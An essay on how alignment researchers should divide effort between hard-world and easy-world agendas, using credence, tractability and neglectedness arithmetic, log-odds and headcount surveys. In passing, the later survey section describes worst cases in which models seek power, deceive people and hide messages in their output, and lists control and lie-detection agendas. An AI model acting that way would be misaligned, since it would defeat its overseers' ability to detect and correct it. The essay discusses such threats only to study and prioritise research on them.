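Suppose a field has 75% credence that alignment is hard and 20% that it is easy, and the stakes are the same in both cases. Suppose also that 50 people work on a hard-world agenda and 500 on an easy one. These headcounts are invented, and for now they can stand in for total effort. Leaving out the stakes, which cancel, the next researcher's value is the credence times the tractability divided by the headcount:

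- on the hard agenda, 0.75 × *k*ₕ / 50 = 0.015 × *k*ₕ
- on the easy agenda, 0.20 × *k*ₑ / 500 = 0.0004 × *k*ₑ

If the agendas are equally tractable, the next researcher does 37.5 times as much good on the hard one. A factor of 10 comes from the headcounts and the other 3.75 from the credences. The easy agenda is the better choice only if the hard agenda's tractability is less than about 1/37 of its rival's. This ratio is the hard agenda's break-even tractability. With equal stakes, it equals

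(*c*ₑ / *c*ₕ) × (*x*ₕ / *x*ₑ)

where *c* is the credence and *x* the headcount. In concrete terms, if doubling the easy agenda would add 10 percentage points to the chance of solving the easy case, doubling the hard agenda would have to add at least 0.27 points to the chance of solving the hard case.

Tractability in this sense differs from each person's productivity, which does not affect the choice when returns are logarithmic. A hard agenda falls below break-even only if proportional increases in effort achieve very little.

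The calculation also has to treat each difficulty level separately. Moorhouse illustrates why with a box that contains one of two puzzles, chosen by a coin flip. One pays $1,000 but has less than a 0.1% chance of being solved in an hour. The other pays $1 and is trivially easy. The average reward is about $500 and the average chance of success is about a half, so multiplying the averages suggests that an hour's work is worth about $250. It is actually worth less than a dollar, because the puzzle with the large reward is the one that is almost impossible to solve. Someone who multiplied the average importance of alignment by its average tractability across all difficulty levels could make the same mistake.

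### The next researcher and the final division

A small headcount is a reason for the next person to join an agenda, but it doesn't show how large the agenda should eventually be, because neglectedness falls as people join. With logarithmic returns, the best final division gives each agenda a share proportional to the product of its credence, stakes and tractability. Current headcounts affect this division only through their total. The table applies both calculations to the 550 researchers in the example.

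| Tractability of the hard agenda, relative to the easy one | Good done by the next researcher on the hard agenda, relative to the easy one | Best final division (hard / easy) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5 times as much | 434 / 116 |
| 1/10 | 3.75 times as much | 150 / 400 |
| 1/37.5 | the same | 50 / 500 |
| 1/100 | about three-eighths as much | 20 / 530 |

If the hard agenda is a tenth as tractable as the easy one, the next researcher should join the hard agenda, and it should grow to three times its present size. Yet 400 of the 550 researchers should still work on the easy case, even though the field thinks the hard case is nearly four times as likely. So someone who says the hard agenda needs more people could be right, as could someone who says most people should work elsewhere. 80,000 Hours recommends that communities ask what the ideal allocation is and which direction to move in, instead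 of looking for the single most pressing problem.

Break-even tractability is also the relative tractability at which the existing division is best. For a field with the same credences and 20 people on the hard agenda for every 80 on the easy one, it is 1/15. Under logarithmic returns, that division is right only if doubling the number of researchers on the hard agenda would achieve a fifteenth as much as doubling the number on the easy one. (The 1/160 from Kitcher's exponential function for a similar field is a different measure, which compares the first researcher on each agenda.) A much smaller gap in tractability would justify keeping just over half the researchers on the easy agenda, because with these credences the hard agenda should get a minority whenever it is less than about 27% as tractable.

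### How much tractability varies

A hard-world agenda could plausibly be a quarter as tractable as its rival, but it is less clear that it could be a thirty-seventh as tractable. Some people who study cause prioritisation think gaps that large are unusual.

Cotton-Barratt's reason is that *k* depends on a logarithm, ln(*y*/*z*). This is 2.3 if the most effort a problem could need is 10 times what people have already put in, and 23 if it is 10 billion times. A billionfold disagreement about the most effort a problem could need therefore changes the estimate of its tractability only tenfold, provided that the problem is probably soluble and might be easy.

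Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, reaches a similar conclusion without the box. Kwa takes a 10% chance of success per doubling of resources as a baseline. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, to reach even a 10% chance. Kwa thought that humanity could do far better than this on most problems solvable in theory, including starting a Mars colony and proving the Riemann hypothesis. A problem ten times more tractable than the baseline would need just one doubling to solve, and people rarely leave important problems that easy unsolved. So with logarithmic returns, most problems worth considering should fall within a 100-fold range of tractability.

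Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of Kwa's examples. This supports Kwa's earlier guess that a large increase in resources would solve the problem. But much of the increase was AI labour, so the proof is little evidence of how much twice as many mathematicians would have achieved.

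The break-even figure of 1/37 is inside Kwa's range, so the range alone can't settle which agenda wins. If the easy agenda is at Kwa's baseline, the hard agenda is at least a tenth as tractable anywhere in the range, and it still wins comfortably. It can lose within the range only if the easy agenda is unusually tractable. Even if doubling the hard agenda solved only 1% of its problem, the easy agenda would win only if doubling it solved more than 37.5% of its own. At that rate, fewer than three doublings would solve the whole easy problem. This is possible if alignment is easy, but then the first 500 people may already have done most of the work.

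Others allow for much wider gaps. 80,000 Hours' scoring table for tractability runs from 0.01% of a problem solved per doubling to 100%, a 10,000-fold range. A discussion under Kwa's post suggests why people disagree. One commenter imagined a high-school student who has already spent 100 hours on a maths problem of unknown difficulty. The commenter thought the student's chance of solving it in the next 100 hours was surely below 100% and probably above 1%, because there might be some trick. Another replied that a student who had tried every tool they knew, and had no way to learn new ones, could reasonably put the chance below 1%. Kwa's range suits people who know little about a problem but is less reliable for those who have worked on it long enough to know where they are stuck.

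### A small headcount as evidence

Tractability and neglectedness are often related, though the framework treats them as separate factors. 80,000 Hours warns that neglectedness is a good sign only if others neglect the problem for bad reasons. It gives the example of ageing, where few institutes work on preventing the causes, partly because many scientists think this is very hard. Another of Kwa's commenters had looked into extreme heat adaptation as a cause for donors and could not find any organisation to fund.

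A headcount of 50 affects the estimate in two ways. It makes each newcomer a larger proportional increase, but it may also be evidence that earlier researchers tried the agenda and gave up. If they did, the tenfold advantage from the headcounts could disappear once *k* reflects this. If people stayed away for reasons unrelated to the agenda's prospects, such as pay, the advantage remains. Neglectedness is useful as a signal that good opportunities may remain, but it has no value in itself.

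The headcount can also be wrong. *ITN 201* (Lizka, 2025), a guide to common mistakes with the framework, notes that people tend to define a problem broadly when they estimate its importance and narrowly when they count who is working on it. Suppose that, besides the 50 people on the hard-world agenda, 200 others do work that would help just as much in a hard world but call it something else. The tractability at which the hard agenda breaks even then rises fivefold, from about 1/37 to 1/7.5.

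Lizka adds that people overlook future effort, especially on problems that AI systems will work on as soon as they can. This could matter even more for alignment. If AI systems eventually contribute as much as 5,000 researchers to each agenda before the deadline, the totals become 5,050 for the hard agenda and 5,500 for the easy one. The hard agenda is then only slightly more neglected, and its break-even tractability is about 1/4. Almost all of its remaining advantage comes from the field's credences.

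### Whether hard alignment is an exception

Some problems are far less tractable than Kwa's range allows. Building a perpetual motion machine is one, since *p* is practically zero. Level 10 on Martin's scale, where nothing would align the AI, belongs in this group by definition, unlike levels 8 and 9. It is safest to subtract any credence in level 10 from the hard agenda's share before doing the calculation. If level 10 accounts for 25 of the 75 percentage points, the break-even tractability rises only from 1/37 to 1/25.

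A subtler version of this problem arises when an agenda's supporters count the value of solving a whole problem that it could solve only in part. Lizka doubts that any amount of technical alignment research could reduce the risk from rogue AI to nearly zero. Lizka also shows how Kwa's range can hide such limits. Someone can redefine a cause to include neighbouring problems that are 1,000 times as important and perhaps hopeless, then argue that tractability can't have fallen by more than a factor of 100. The cause now looks ten times better, although the next dollar would pay for the same work. Supporters of a hard-world agenda make a similar mistake if they credit it with the whole value of safe superintelligence when it could realistically produce at most a theory of one part of the problem.

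Departures from logarithmic returns could matter in either direction. *Against neglectedness* uses friendly AI, an older name for aligned AI, as an example of a problem where almost all the value comes when the last piece is finished. If the solution takes a fixed amount of work, the essay argues, every hour is worth the same, however many people already work on the problem. This is right for something like a railway, where engineers know roughly how much work remains. Moorhouse compares open questions in alignment to Fermat's last theorem, which could have taken six months or, as it turned out, more than three centuries. When the amount of work needed is this uncertain, an extra hour is valuable only for the small chance that it completes the solution, and that chance falls as *z* grows.

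*Against neglectedness* is more persuasive in its objection that the framework ignores how fast returns diminish. Under constant returns, the tenfold difference in headcount gives the hard agenda no advantage, so the hard agenda loses if its return function is less than 1/3.75 as large as the easy one's. Under square-root returns the threshold is about 1/12, and for returns of the form −1/*x* it is 1/375. The 1/37 threshold therefore depends as much on the assumption of logarithmic returns as on the headcounts.

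Returns are least likely to be logarithmic when an agenda is very small. One of Kwa's commenters gives the example of COVID vaccines, where raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would have made no real difference because neither sum could pay for supplying billions of people, while going from $100 billion to $200 billion would have. Feng believes that most real returns are S-shaped. In Cotton-Barratt's terms, an agenda with 50 people might not have reached the left-hand edge of the box. In that case, one more researcher would achieve almost nothing, though another 200 might achieve a great deal.

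Kwa also makes an exception for problems that nobody has a plan for attacking. Richard Hamming, who worked at Bell Labs, said that time travel, teleportation and antigravity were not important problems for this reason, however valuable solving them would be. Hard alignment is at least a little better off, since there are research programmes aimed at it, though people dispute whether any of them amounts to an attack. A commenter on Kwa's post quotes Rob Bensinger as saying that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares works, saw no promising angle of attack on the core of the problem. Some of the people most confident that alignment is hard also think that extra researchers would achieve least, which makes it awkward to estimate credence and tractability separately. A field that adopted their credences but kept an optimist's view of tractability would send too many people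 to the hard case.

The deadline is probably the most serious reason to treat hard alignment as an exception. Cotton-Barratt's example of a problem that is certainly far from solved, with θ close to zero, is sending people to other stars. For most research, a low chance of success this year barely weakens the case for funding it, because money spent now still brings the eventual solution forward. But alignment research has to succeed before very powerful AI arrives. If the hard case needs at least 10,000 researcher-years and the field will manage only 2,000 by then, another researcher makes no difference, and the logarithmic formula is wrong.

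But people are rarely certain of this, and even a small chance that a solution is within reach matters a lot when an agenda is neglected. Someone might accept the invented headcounts and think the two agendas would be equally tractable if a solution to the hard case were within reach. They should then prefer the easy agenda for the next researcher only if they are more than 97% sure that the solution is out of reach. The person who proposed the credence-weighted rule says only that hard-world agendas will probably take too long.

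## Difficulty levels at which extra work changes the outcome

One more alignment researcher changes nothing if a solution is out of reach before powerful AI arrives, or if ordinary training already produces well-behaved systems. Some people conclude that effort should go to the difficulty levels in between, where extra work could change the outcome. Someone who reasons this way can believe that alignment is probably very hard and still work mostly on the less likely case that it is easier.

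### The argument for the middle

*Different senses of alignment by default*, a post about AI policy, builds this argument around "affectable worlds", the possible worlds in which human choices have the greatest marginal effect on the outcome. The forum LessWrong automatically rejected the post under its rule against AI-assisted writing. The rejection doesn't count against the argument, since readers can check each step themselves.

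The post sorts views about difficulty into five positions, which mostly concern how far people would have to depart from business as usual. Martin's scale instead ranks the techniques that would be enough.

| Position | What it would take to avoid catastrophe | What extra effort would change |
|---|---|---|
| Strong alignment by default | Nothing, because advanced intelligence brings good behaviour with it | Nothing about alignment |
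| Semi-weak alignment by default | Ordinary market incentives to sell safe products | Little |
| Weak alignment by default | Market incentives, plus normal levels of concern among staff and the usual policy responses | Little |
| Tractable alignment | Targeted research, feasible new policies and unusual concern for safety | A great deal |
| Intractable alignment | Radical limits on AI development | Little, unless it slows development |

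The argument then runs as follows:

1. If alignment happens by default, things go well whether or not anyone makes a special effort.
2. If alignment is intractable, things go badly however many people do research.
3. In between, special effort is necessary and is likely to be enough.
4. The value of an intervention is the probability of the world it is meant for, times its value in that world, times its tractability.
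5. So the middle can deserve most of the effort even if its probability is well below 50%.

The product in step 4 is the calculation from the previous section without a term for neglectedness, an omission that turns out to matter.

Step 1 depends on what "by default" includes. One forum commenter puts the chance of alignment by default at about 40%, but takes "default" to mean that hundreds of very smart people work day and night on existing techniques. In that world the outcome may depend heavily on those hundreds of people, but not on one more joining them. Other writers use the phrase to describe a property of the models. The newsletter *Monday AI Radar 22* reports Harry Law's explanation that models trained on an immense body of human text are predisposed to understand and pursue human values. It also reports Ryan Greenblatt's reply that current models show a pattern of mundane misalignment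 that could become catastrophic if nobody fixes it. If Greenblatt is right, models can seem aligned by default when people are in fact continually fixing their misalignment.

In worlds where alignment is easy, there is still useful work to do on other problems, such as misuse. *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* recommends spreading bets across several possible worlds and assigning substantial probability to alignment by default, even though few informed people expect it.

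Step 2 is about research. According to the post, the useful response to intractable worlds is to restrict, pause or stop the development of more capable AI, probably through international agreements. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made a similar move in 2024, when it announced that policy and communications would probably be a higher priority than research. Dhar and Sedoc (2026), in *The Solution to AI’s Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, also turn from technology to policy, though a milder one. They consider hard guarantees from the technology "practically impossible" and want legislation and company self-monitoring to govern how people use it. Their premise is weaker than intractability, since research could make a catastrophe much less likely without providing a hard guarantee.

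Slowing AI down may not be tractable either. According to the post, coordination and enforcement would be immensely difficult, and policies designed for an intractable world could do harm in a tractable one. There is some interest in the idea within the industry. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called *We Must Pace The Frontier* in September 2026. *Who Aligns the Aligners?* (Byrne, 2026), a critical response, objects that there is no evidence for the most extreme remedy, total state control. But if slowing AI is the best response to an intractable world, a 75% credence in that world is a reason to hire people who work on treaties, and it doesn't determine how many theorists to hire.

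Step 3 is close to true by definition. The post defines a tractable world as one where concerted effort can solve the problem, so effort does the most good there. The real disagreement is about which difficulty levels count as tractable. Someone who thinks a good theory of how AI systems generalise is within reach would include level 8 of Martin's scale. They could accept every step of the argument and still work on what most people would call a hard-world agenda.

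The post assigns a bit below 50% credence to tractable alignment, substantial credence to weak alignment by default, and much less to intractable alignment. For someone with those beliefs, the world where extra work most changes the outcome may well be the most probable one too, so they need the argument less than a pessimist would. The argument matters more for someone who is 75% confident that alignment is very hard, and for them it needs numbers to support it.

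### The success curve

People often picture the argument as an S-shaped curve. The height of the curve is the chance of a good outcome, and the horizontal position combines everything that affects that chance, including how hard the problem is and how much good work people have done. The curve is steepest in the middle. It is almost flat at the far left because failure is nearly certain there, and at the far right because success is nearly certain.

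The usual curve is the logistic one, which measures horizontal position in log-odds. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 50% chance is odds of 1 and a 1% chance is odds of 1/99. The natural logarithms of these odds are 0 and about −4.6. If *s* is the log-odds, the chance of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

and the slope of the curve is *p*(1 − *p*). This is 0.25 where success stands at 50% and 0.0099 where it stands at 1%. The same expression is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, which gives a precise sense to the post's remark that outcomes in tractable worlds have high variance.

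Suppose a piece of work adds 0.1 to the log-odds of success at every difficulty level, which multiplies the odds by about 1.105. The table again uses credences of 75%, 20% and 5%, and the starting chances of success are invented.

| World | Credence | Chance of success before | Chance after | Gain × credence (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 75% | 1% | 1.10% | 0.08 |
| Middle | 20% | 50% | 52.50% | 0.50 |
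| Solved by default | 5% | 99% | 99.09% | 0.005 |

The work adds about 2.5 percentage points in the middle world and 0.1 in the hard one. Weighted by credence, the middle world still accounts for more than six times as much of the benefit as the hard world (6.7 times for very small gains). With 75% credence in the hard world, a credence of just over 3% in the middle world would make their expected benefits equal.

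This result depends heavily on the 1% chance of success in the hard world. At about 7%, the two worlds would contribute equally, and at 10% the hard world would contribute more. Both 1% and 7% are pessimistic, and it is difficult to imagine what evidence could distinguish them for systems that nobody has built.

### When the gains are unequal

The table also assumes that the same work adds equally to the log-odds in every world, which is unlikely to be true of real agendas. Better RLHF might add 0.1 in the middle world and nothing in the hard one, or it might make the hard one worse by hiding problems. A theory of generalisation might help most in the hard world and still help a little in the middle one.

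So the comparison has to include each agenda's effect in every world. With the credences above, a practical agenda that adds 0.1 to the chance of success in the middle world and nothing elsewhere raises the overall chance by 0.50 percentage points. A theoretical agenda that adds 0.3 in the hard world and 0.05 in the middle world raises it by 0.51 points. Nearly half of that gain comes from the middle world, even though the agenda's supporters would probably describe it as work on the hard case. Solutions that also help in easier worlds can close much of the gap.

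Crowding can also keep extra work from changing the outcome. In a discussion about takeoff speeds, meaning how quickly AI goes from roughly human abilities to far beyond them, one participant argued that safety researchers should generally focus on fast takeoff, because people will have done much less safety work in total if takeoff is fast, so each extra piece should have a larger effect. Another asked whether this depended on where the chance of success sat on an S-shaped curve, since a fast takeoff might belong at the flat left end, where extra work makes little difference.

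The reply accepted that some adjustment was due but thought it should be modest, because none of the arguments about how difficult alignment will be are very robust. It also argued that an S-shape is plausible if the horizontal axis shows effort on a logarithmic scale, but that extra work would then probably have more effect towards the left of the curve than in the middle. To be justifiably confident in an S-shape on a linear scale, one would need to understand the problem very well.

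Plotting effort on a logarithmic rather than a linear axis can change where extra work seems to help most. Suppose doubling the total effort doubles the odds of success, and an even chance requires 1,000 researcher-years. The chance of success then follows a logistic curve on a logarithmic scale of effort. If a slow takeoff leaves time for 1,000 researcher-years, the chance is 50%, and if a fast one leaves time for only 100, it is 9%. One more researcher-year adds about 0.025 percentage points in the slow case and 0.083 in the fast case, over three times as much. The logistic curve is only about a third as steep in the fast case, but its slope measures the gain from a proportional increase in effort, and one year is a ten times larger proportional increase on 100 than on 1,000.

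On this curve, the first researcher-year adds the most. If the odds respond more sharply, so that doubling the effort quadruples them, the most valuable researcher-year comes when the chance of success is 25%. That chance approaches 50% only when the odds respond extremely sharply to effort.

A world that is on the left just because its problem is harder gets no benefit from this. If the same research counts equally in both worlds, an extra year is the same proportional increase in each, and the middle world keeps its advantage. A hard world gains only if a separate, smaller group is working on it. With the previous section's invented headcounts of 50 people on a hard-world agenda and 500 on an easy one, the tenfold difference in crowding outweighs the middle world's 6.7-fold advantage. If the odds in each world are proportional to the number of people on its agenda, the next researcher does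 about 1.5 times as much good on the hard agenda, even though it has only a 1% chance of success and the easy one has a 50% chance. If neglectedness were left out of the product, the easy agenda would come out ahead.

Uncertainty about difficulty further weakens the case for the middle. A broad prior spreads credence over many possible difficulties, so it won't put the whole 75% at a single point on the curve. Suppose 50 percentage points go to worlds where the chance of success is 1%, and the other 25 to worlds where it is 10%. An equal gain in log-odds would then be worth only about 1.7 times as much in the middle world as in the hard ones, down from 6.4 times. More than four-fifths of the hard worlds' contribution would come from those with a 10% chance.

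There is some reason to keep that third. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, says that two years before Enrico Fermi built the first nuclear pile, Fermi thought fission chain reactions were 50 years off, if anyone could ever produce them. Yudkowsky was discussing how soon powerful AI might arrive, but a forum commenter applied the example to alignment research, which might also look hopeless shortly before a breakthrough. One story about physics doesn't show how often this happens, but putting all 75 points at 1% would require thinking that it's very rare.

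### Death with dignity

Yudkowsky himself is far more pessimistic than these examples. In a post on 1 April 2022, he argued that humanity was very unlikely to survive the arrival of powerful AI and suggested that people aim to help it "die with dignity". *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (Ladish, 2022) quotes him as writing that doubling humanity's chances "will only take them from 0% to 0%". Ladish had heard him say basically the same things on other days, which suggests he was serious despite the post's April Fools' Day date and the joke in its title.

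*MIRI’s “Death with Dignity” in 60 seconds* explains the proposal as a remedy for a weakness in human psychology. People who care about a goal but see no decent chance of reaching it often do nothing towards it, instead of whatever has the best chance. They may stay in bed, or take a well-paid technology job and spend the money on short-term pleasures. The proposal has them aim for dignity, which they can still increase.

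Yudkowsky measures dignity by humanity's log-odds of survival, so a project that doubles the odds adds the same dignity whether it raises the chance from 50% to 67% or from 0.001% to 0.002%. This measure removes the preference for worlds of middling difficulty. In the earlier table, a gain of 0.1 in log-odds would count equally in every row, and multiplying by the credences would give the three worlds weights of 75, 20 and 5.

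Those are the shares in the credence-weighted rule. If the log-odds in each world rise at the same rate with the logarithm of the number of people working on it, a split of exactly 75/20/5 maximises average log-odds. Someone who valued log-odds would have a principled reason to divide a field by credence. They would also have to put five people on the case that needs no solving, since raising 99% to 99.09% would count as much as raising 1% to 1.10%.

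But the result depends on calculating the log-odds separately in each world and then averaging. If we instead take the log-odds of the overall chance of survival, plans rank exactly as they would by the chance itself, because one always rises with the other, and the preference for middle difficulty levels returns.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's proposal showed that averaging log-odds leads to odd choices. One option might give a fixed 0.5% chance of survival, while a gamble gives either a 0.1% or a 1% chance, with equal probability. The gamble's overall chance is 0.55%, so anyone who wants humanity to survive should take it. But its average log-odds correspond to a chance of about 0.32%, so someone maximising average log-odds would turn it down. They might even avoid learning how bad the situation is, because news that could go either way can lower their average log-odds.

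One defence of log-odds in the same discussion is that they serve as a short-term guide. When the chance of success is low, a contribution that looks almost worthless now may matter a great deal if others follow. Starting from 1%, one doubling of the odds raises the chance to 2%, and seven doublings raise it to 56%. Without the first doubling, the other six would raise it only to 39%, so the first adds one percentage point on its own but 17 if the other six follow.

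This is a good reason not to judge each piece of research only by the present chance of success. But another commenter pointed out that someone who confidently expects six more doublings should already put the chance of survival at about 39%, and so was never at the bottom of the curve. The defence works best for people whose low estimates leave out progress they half expect.

### Weighting hopeful worlds and assuming them

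Yudkowsky also distrusted arguments for focusing on the middle difficulty level because people who start by giving extra weight to worlds where their work would matter can end up planning as if one of those worlds were real. The weighted calculation keeps 75% on the hard world throughout and counts what a plan does there as well as in the middle world. Planning as if the middle world were real replaces its 20% with 100% and ignores the other worlds.

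The two policies can recommend opposite actions. For example, a training method might raise the chance of success in the middle world from 50% to 52.5% but hide deception so well that it eliminates the 1% chance of success in the hard world. Someone who acts as if the middle world were real will adopt the method. Weighting each change by the probability of its world gives a gain of 0.50 percentage points and a loss of 0.75, which favors rejecting it. The hard world is likely enough that losing even a 1% chance of success there outweighs the gain in the middle world.

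*Different senses of alignment by default* blurs this distinction when it refers to people who think they "should act as if" they live in a tractable world. A second version of the post, *Senses of alignment by default*, adds a portfolio closer to the weighted policy. Most investment would go to interventions that matter in tractable worlds, and some would maintain the capacity for stronger measures, such as monitoring and international coordination, in case the world is more hostile. The post also includes the condition that policies should do no harm if alignment turns out to be easier than expected. The training example suggests that the same condition should apply if alignment turns out to be harder.

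Yudkowsky warns about making such assumptions repeatedly. Someone meets an unpleasant fact, reasons that everyone is doomed if it is true, and assumes that it's false. Then they do the same with another. If three independent assumptions each have a 30% chance of being true, the chance that all three hold is 0.3³, or 2.7%. Yudkowsky thinks people who reason this way usually don't keep count of their assumptions. He also thinks that if expected value ever justified staking everything on an improbable assumption, a person could do it only once.

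The same arithmetic shows how much each assumption reduces the value of the work. Work that adds 2.5 percentage points in a world with a 30% probability adds 0.75 points overall. If it needs a second assumption with a 30% probability, it adds 0.22 points, and with a third it adds 0.07. That is slightly less than the 0.08 points from the hard-world row of the table, where success stood at 1%. With these figures, a researcher could make two comfortable assumptions and still add more in the middle world than in the hard one, but could not make three.

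Multiplying probabilities can also make a plan look worse than it is. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* warns that people can make almost any event seem improbable by splitting it into enough stages and being falsely modest about each one, though it adds that people also often forget to multiply at all. The assumptions behind an alignment plan are rarely independent. If a 30% assumption holds, a second might then be 60% likely and a third 80%, because the same facts about AI would make all of them true. All three would then have a 14.4% chance of holding, more than five times the 2.7% for three independent 30% assumptions.

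Yudkowsky's objection is not only about arithmetic. He expects plans in a new and treacherous field to work much less often than they seem likely to, so a plan that appears to have a 40% chance has practically none. He also thinks desperate schemes are often harmful and take people away from work that would be useful in the world as it probably is. If humanity survives, he thinks it will be because people kept working on the real situation until something unexpectedly went right and they were ready to use it.

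### Playing to outs

Ladish agreed with much of this but thought that "dying with dignity" would discourage people. He proposed "play to your outs" instead, a phrase from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A player who is far behind gains little by limiting the damage. They do better to work out which cards could still win them the game, called their outs, and play as though one is coming, even if that's unlikely. A good player does this while remembering that they will probably lose.

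This sounds like the habit Yudkowsky warned about, and Ladish accepted that the phrase carries that risk. He replied by distinguishing comfortable improbabilities from "things that have to work in order to avoid extinction". Any successful plan will probably need several things to go right, and Ladish thinks it is legitimate to work on one that every success depends on, even if the others will probably fail. He thinks people who have no outs should look for some instead of settling for the closest thing to one.

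An assumption distorts the choice between plans when some of them could do without it. Suppose a plan can succeed only if governments cooperate, and the chance of that is 30%. Its value is then 30% of what it would be if cooperation were certain. If every other plan needs the same cooperation, they all lose the same fraction of their value, and their ranking stays the same. If only this plan needs it, the others keep their full value, and one of them may now be better.

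Telling the two kinds apart requires knowing the alternatives, and several commenters doubted that anyone does. A *Magic* player knows what is in their own deck, but a researcher may be wrong about whether something is an out and may ruin outs they never noticed. One commenter stressed that "you do not know all your outs". Another thought that when the real hope is that things are less bad than they look, it is better to play sensibly in general than to bet on any particular card. A third imagined 100 people each playing to a different out and getting in one another's way.

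Ladish conceded that outs are very hard to find and that he didn't know of any at the time. He was working on things that outs might require, and he worried more about people failing to look for good plans than about dangerous plans. A leading alignment researcher had just told him that hearing Yudkowsky constantly say every plan would fail had hurt their motivation. Another commenter replied that it is much easier to devise a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem, so the phrase could do harm even if it misled only a few readers.

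A later forum post describes "playing their outs" as acting as if alignment were easy because everyone is doomed otherwise, which Ladish had told people not to do. A commenter pointed out that they had objected to the phrase a year earlier because they worried people would use it this way.

The same post urges people to keep working on hard alignment, based on the same kind of comparison that supports work on the middle. Its author compares the probability of a hard world times the value people can get there with the same product for an easy world, and judges that the hard world is likely enough, and their own plan for it workable enough, to make continuing worthwhile. With the credences in the table, such a plan would have to raise the chance of success in the hard world from 1% to about 1.7% to match work that raises it from 50% to 52.5% in the middle. That means adding about 0.52 to the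 log-odds, compared with 0.1 in the middle. This is demanding, but somebody with an unusually promising idea could reasonably think they would achieve it.

One account of MIRI's outlook applies the same preference to the whole field. It favors research that will probably fail but would help a lot in the world people expect over research that is a bit more likely to succeed but would help only in an unlikely world. It says both should get some effort. Estimating the value of either kind means multiplying one low probability by another, so the calculation alone gives no reason to prefer the first. That preference has to rest on Yudkowsky's claims about how people behave once they start choosing their assumptions.

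### Motivated reasoning about tractability

Because so much depends on tractability, people can easily get the answer they want by adjusting their estimate of how much good the work would do, without changing their stated credences. In the worked example, raising the hard world's chance of success from 1% to 10% is enough to change where the next researcher should work, and no experiment could show that either figure is wrong.

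People on any side of this question can be tempted to believe what suits them. Someone with a good job improving current models has a reason to believe that the middle difficulty levels are where effort counts. An author who finds their own plan for the hard case workable enough has a stake in that plan. And someone tired of failure may find it a relief to conclude that nothing would help.

Institutions can have a similar stake. Connor Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, has grown too close to AI companies. Many of the people who compare alignment research with slowing AI down belong to that movement or take its funding. If Williams is right, they may be too quick to call a slowdown intractable. That would bias the second step of the argument for the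 middle, because how hopeless a hard world is depends on the best available response to it. But close ties don't show that the estimate is wrong, and the problems of enforcing an international pause don't depend on who raises them.

A researcher can guard against some of this by writing down each assumption a plan needs, estimating the probability of each given the ones before it, and then doing the same for the plan they would rather not work on. This at least makes them count the assumptions, though the check is crude and somebody determined to fool themselves can still choose convenient numbers.

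## The case that hard-world agendas are neglected

The earlier example put 50 people on a hard-world agenda and 500 on an easy one. Nobody knows the exact figures, and the size of the gap depends a lot on which agendas count as aimed at the hard case. Some researchers think the gap is large and comes from incentives and habits that would steer people away from hard problems no matter how valuable the work was. If they are right, the small headcount is mainly an opportunity for the next researcher rather than a sign that earlier ones gave up.

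### Counting researchers by agenda

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the third annual survey by the consultancy Arb Research, covers about 70 agendas over the year to November 2025. For most of them, it estimates the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs), counting two half-time researchers as one. It also assigns many agendas a "target case", Arb's best guess at the part of the difficulty range where the work aims to help. In the optimistic case, a model's written reasoning is faithful and models find it hard to deceive people without practice. In the worst case, models often seek power, deceive people from the start and hide messages in their output. The pessimistic case lies between these. Arb also uses the label "average" without defining it, mostly for work that assumes fairly smooth progress.

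These cases match Martin's difficulty scale only roughly. Planner, the scheming factory scheduler at level 6, would belong in the worst case, so some worst-case agendas target difficulty levels below 8.

| Agenda | What its researchers try to do | Target case | FTEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Improve models by adjusting what they produce, as RLHF does | Average | More than 500 |
| Reverse engineering | Work out the algorithms inside a model | Worst | 100–200 |
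| Guaranteed-safe AI | Build systems whose outputs come with guarantees against a formal specification | Worst | 10–100 |
| Control | Get useful work from models that may be trying to sabotage it | Worst | 5–50 |
| Extracting latent knowledge | Find out what a model knows even when it lies | Worst | 20–40 |
| Heuristic explanations | Explain networks formally enough to predict rare, extreme behaviour | Worst | 1–10 |
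| Natural abstractions | Develop a theory of how systems form concepts | Worst | 1–10 |
| Tiling agents | Find out how a system could modify itself and keep its goals | Worst | 1–10 |
| Behaviour alignment theory | Prove what properties powerful systems will have | Worst | 1–10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Define mathematically what it means for two agents to be aligned | Worst | 3 |

The last five rows are theoretical work and total 7 to 43 people. Arb Research also labels agent foundations, the study of what agents and goals are, as worst-case, but has no headcount for it. If a hard world requires theory, the real gap is probably wider than in the invented example.

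But the worst-case label applies not only to theory but also to most attempts to reverse-engineer models and to tests for deception. The 15 worst-case agendas with headcounts total roughly 230 to 690 FTEs, compared with at least 1,000 on average-case agendas. These totals double-count some people, because Arb lets the same person appear under several agendas.

The break-even tractability of hard-world work depends heavily on which researchers are counted. With 75% credence in hard worlds, 20% in easy ones, and equal stakes, it is between 1/44 and 1/270 if only the theorists count and they are compared with the 500 people in iterative alignment. If all the worst-case agendas count and are compared with 1,000 people on average-case ones, it is between about 1/5 and 1/16. Someone could therefore accept every figure in the survey and still think hard-world work is either extremely neglected or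 only moderately so.

The figures are also uncertain. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry, used only public information, and admits that it mostly captures work that people can already write papers about, which probably leaves out some early theoretical work. But even three times the upper estimate for theorists would be only about a quarter of the number of people in iterative alignment.

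*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts people by organisation instead and finds about 600 FTEs in technical AI safety. Each figure is a guess based on staff pages, LinkedIn and published work. Only three active groups are listed under agent foundations, with 2, 5 and 1 FTEs, or 8 in total. The category lost more than half its people when MIRI's technical operation, which had 10, closed in 2024. Adding the four people at the Alignment Research Center, a theory group, and one independent researcher who studies brain-like AI brings the total to 13, about 2% of the field.

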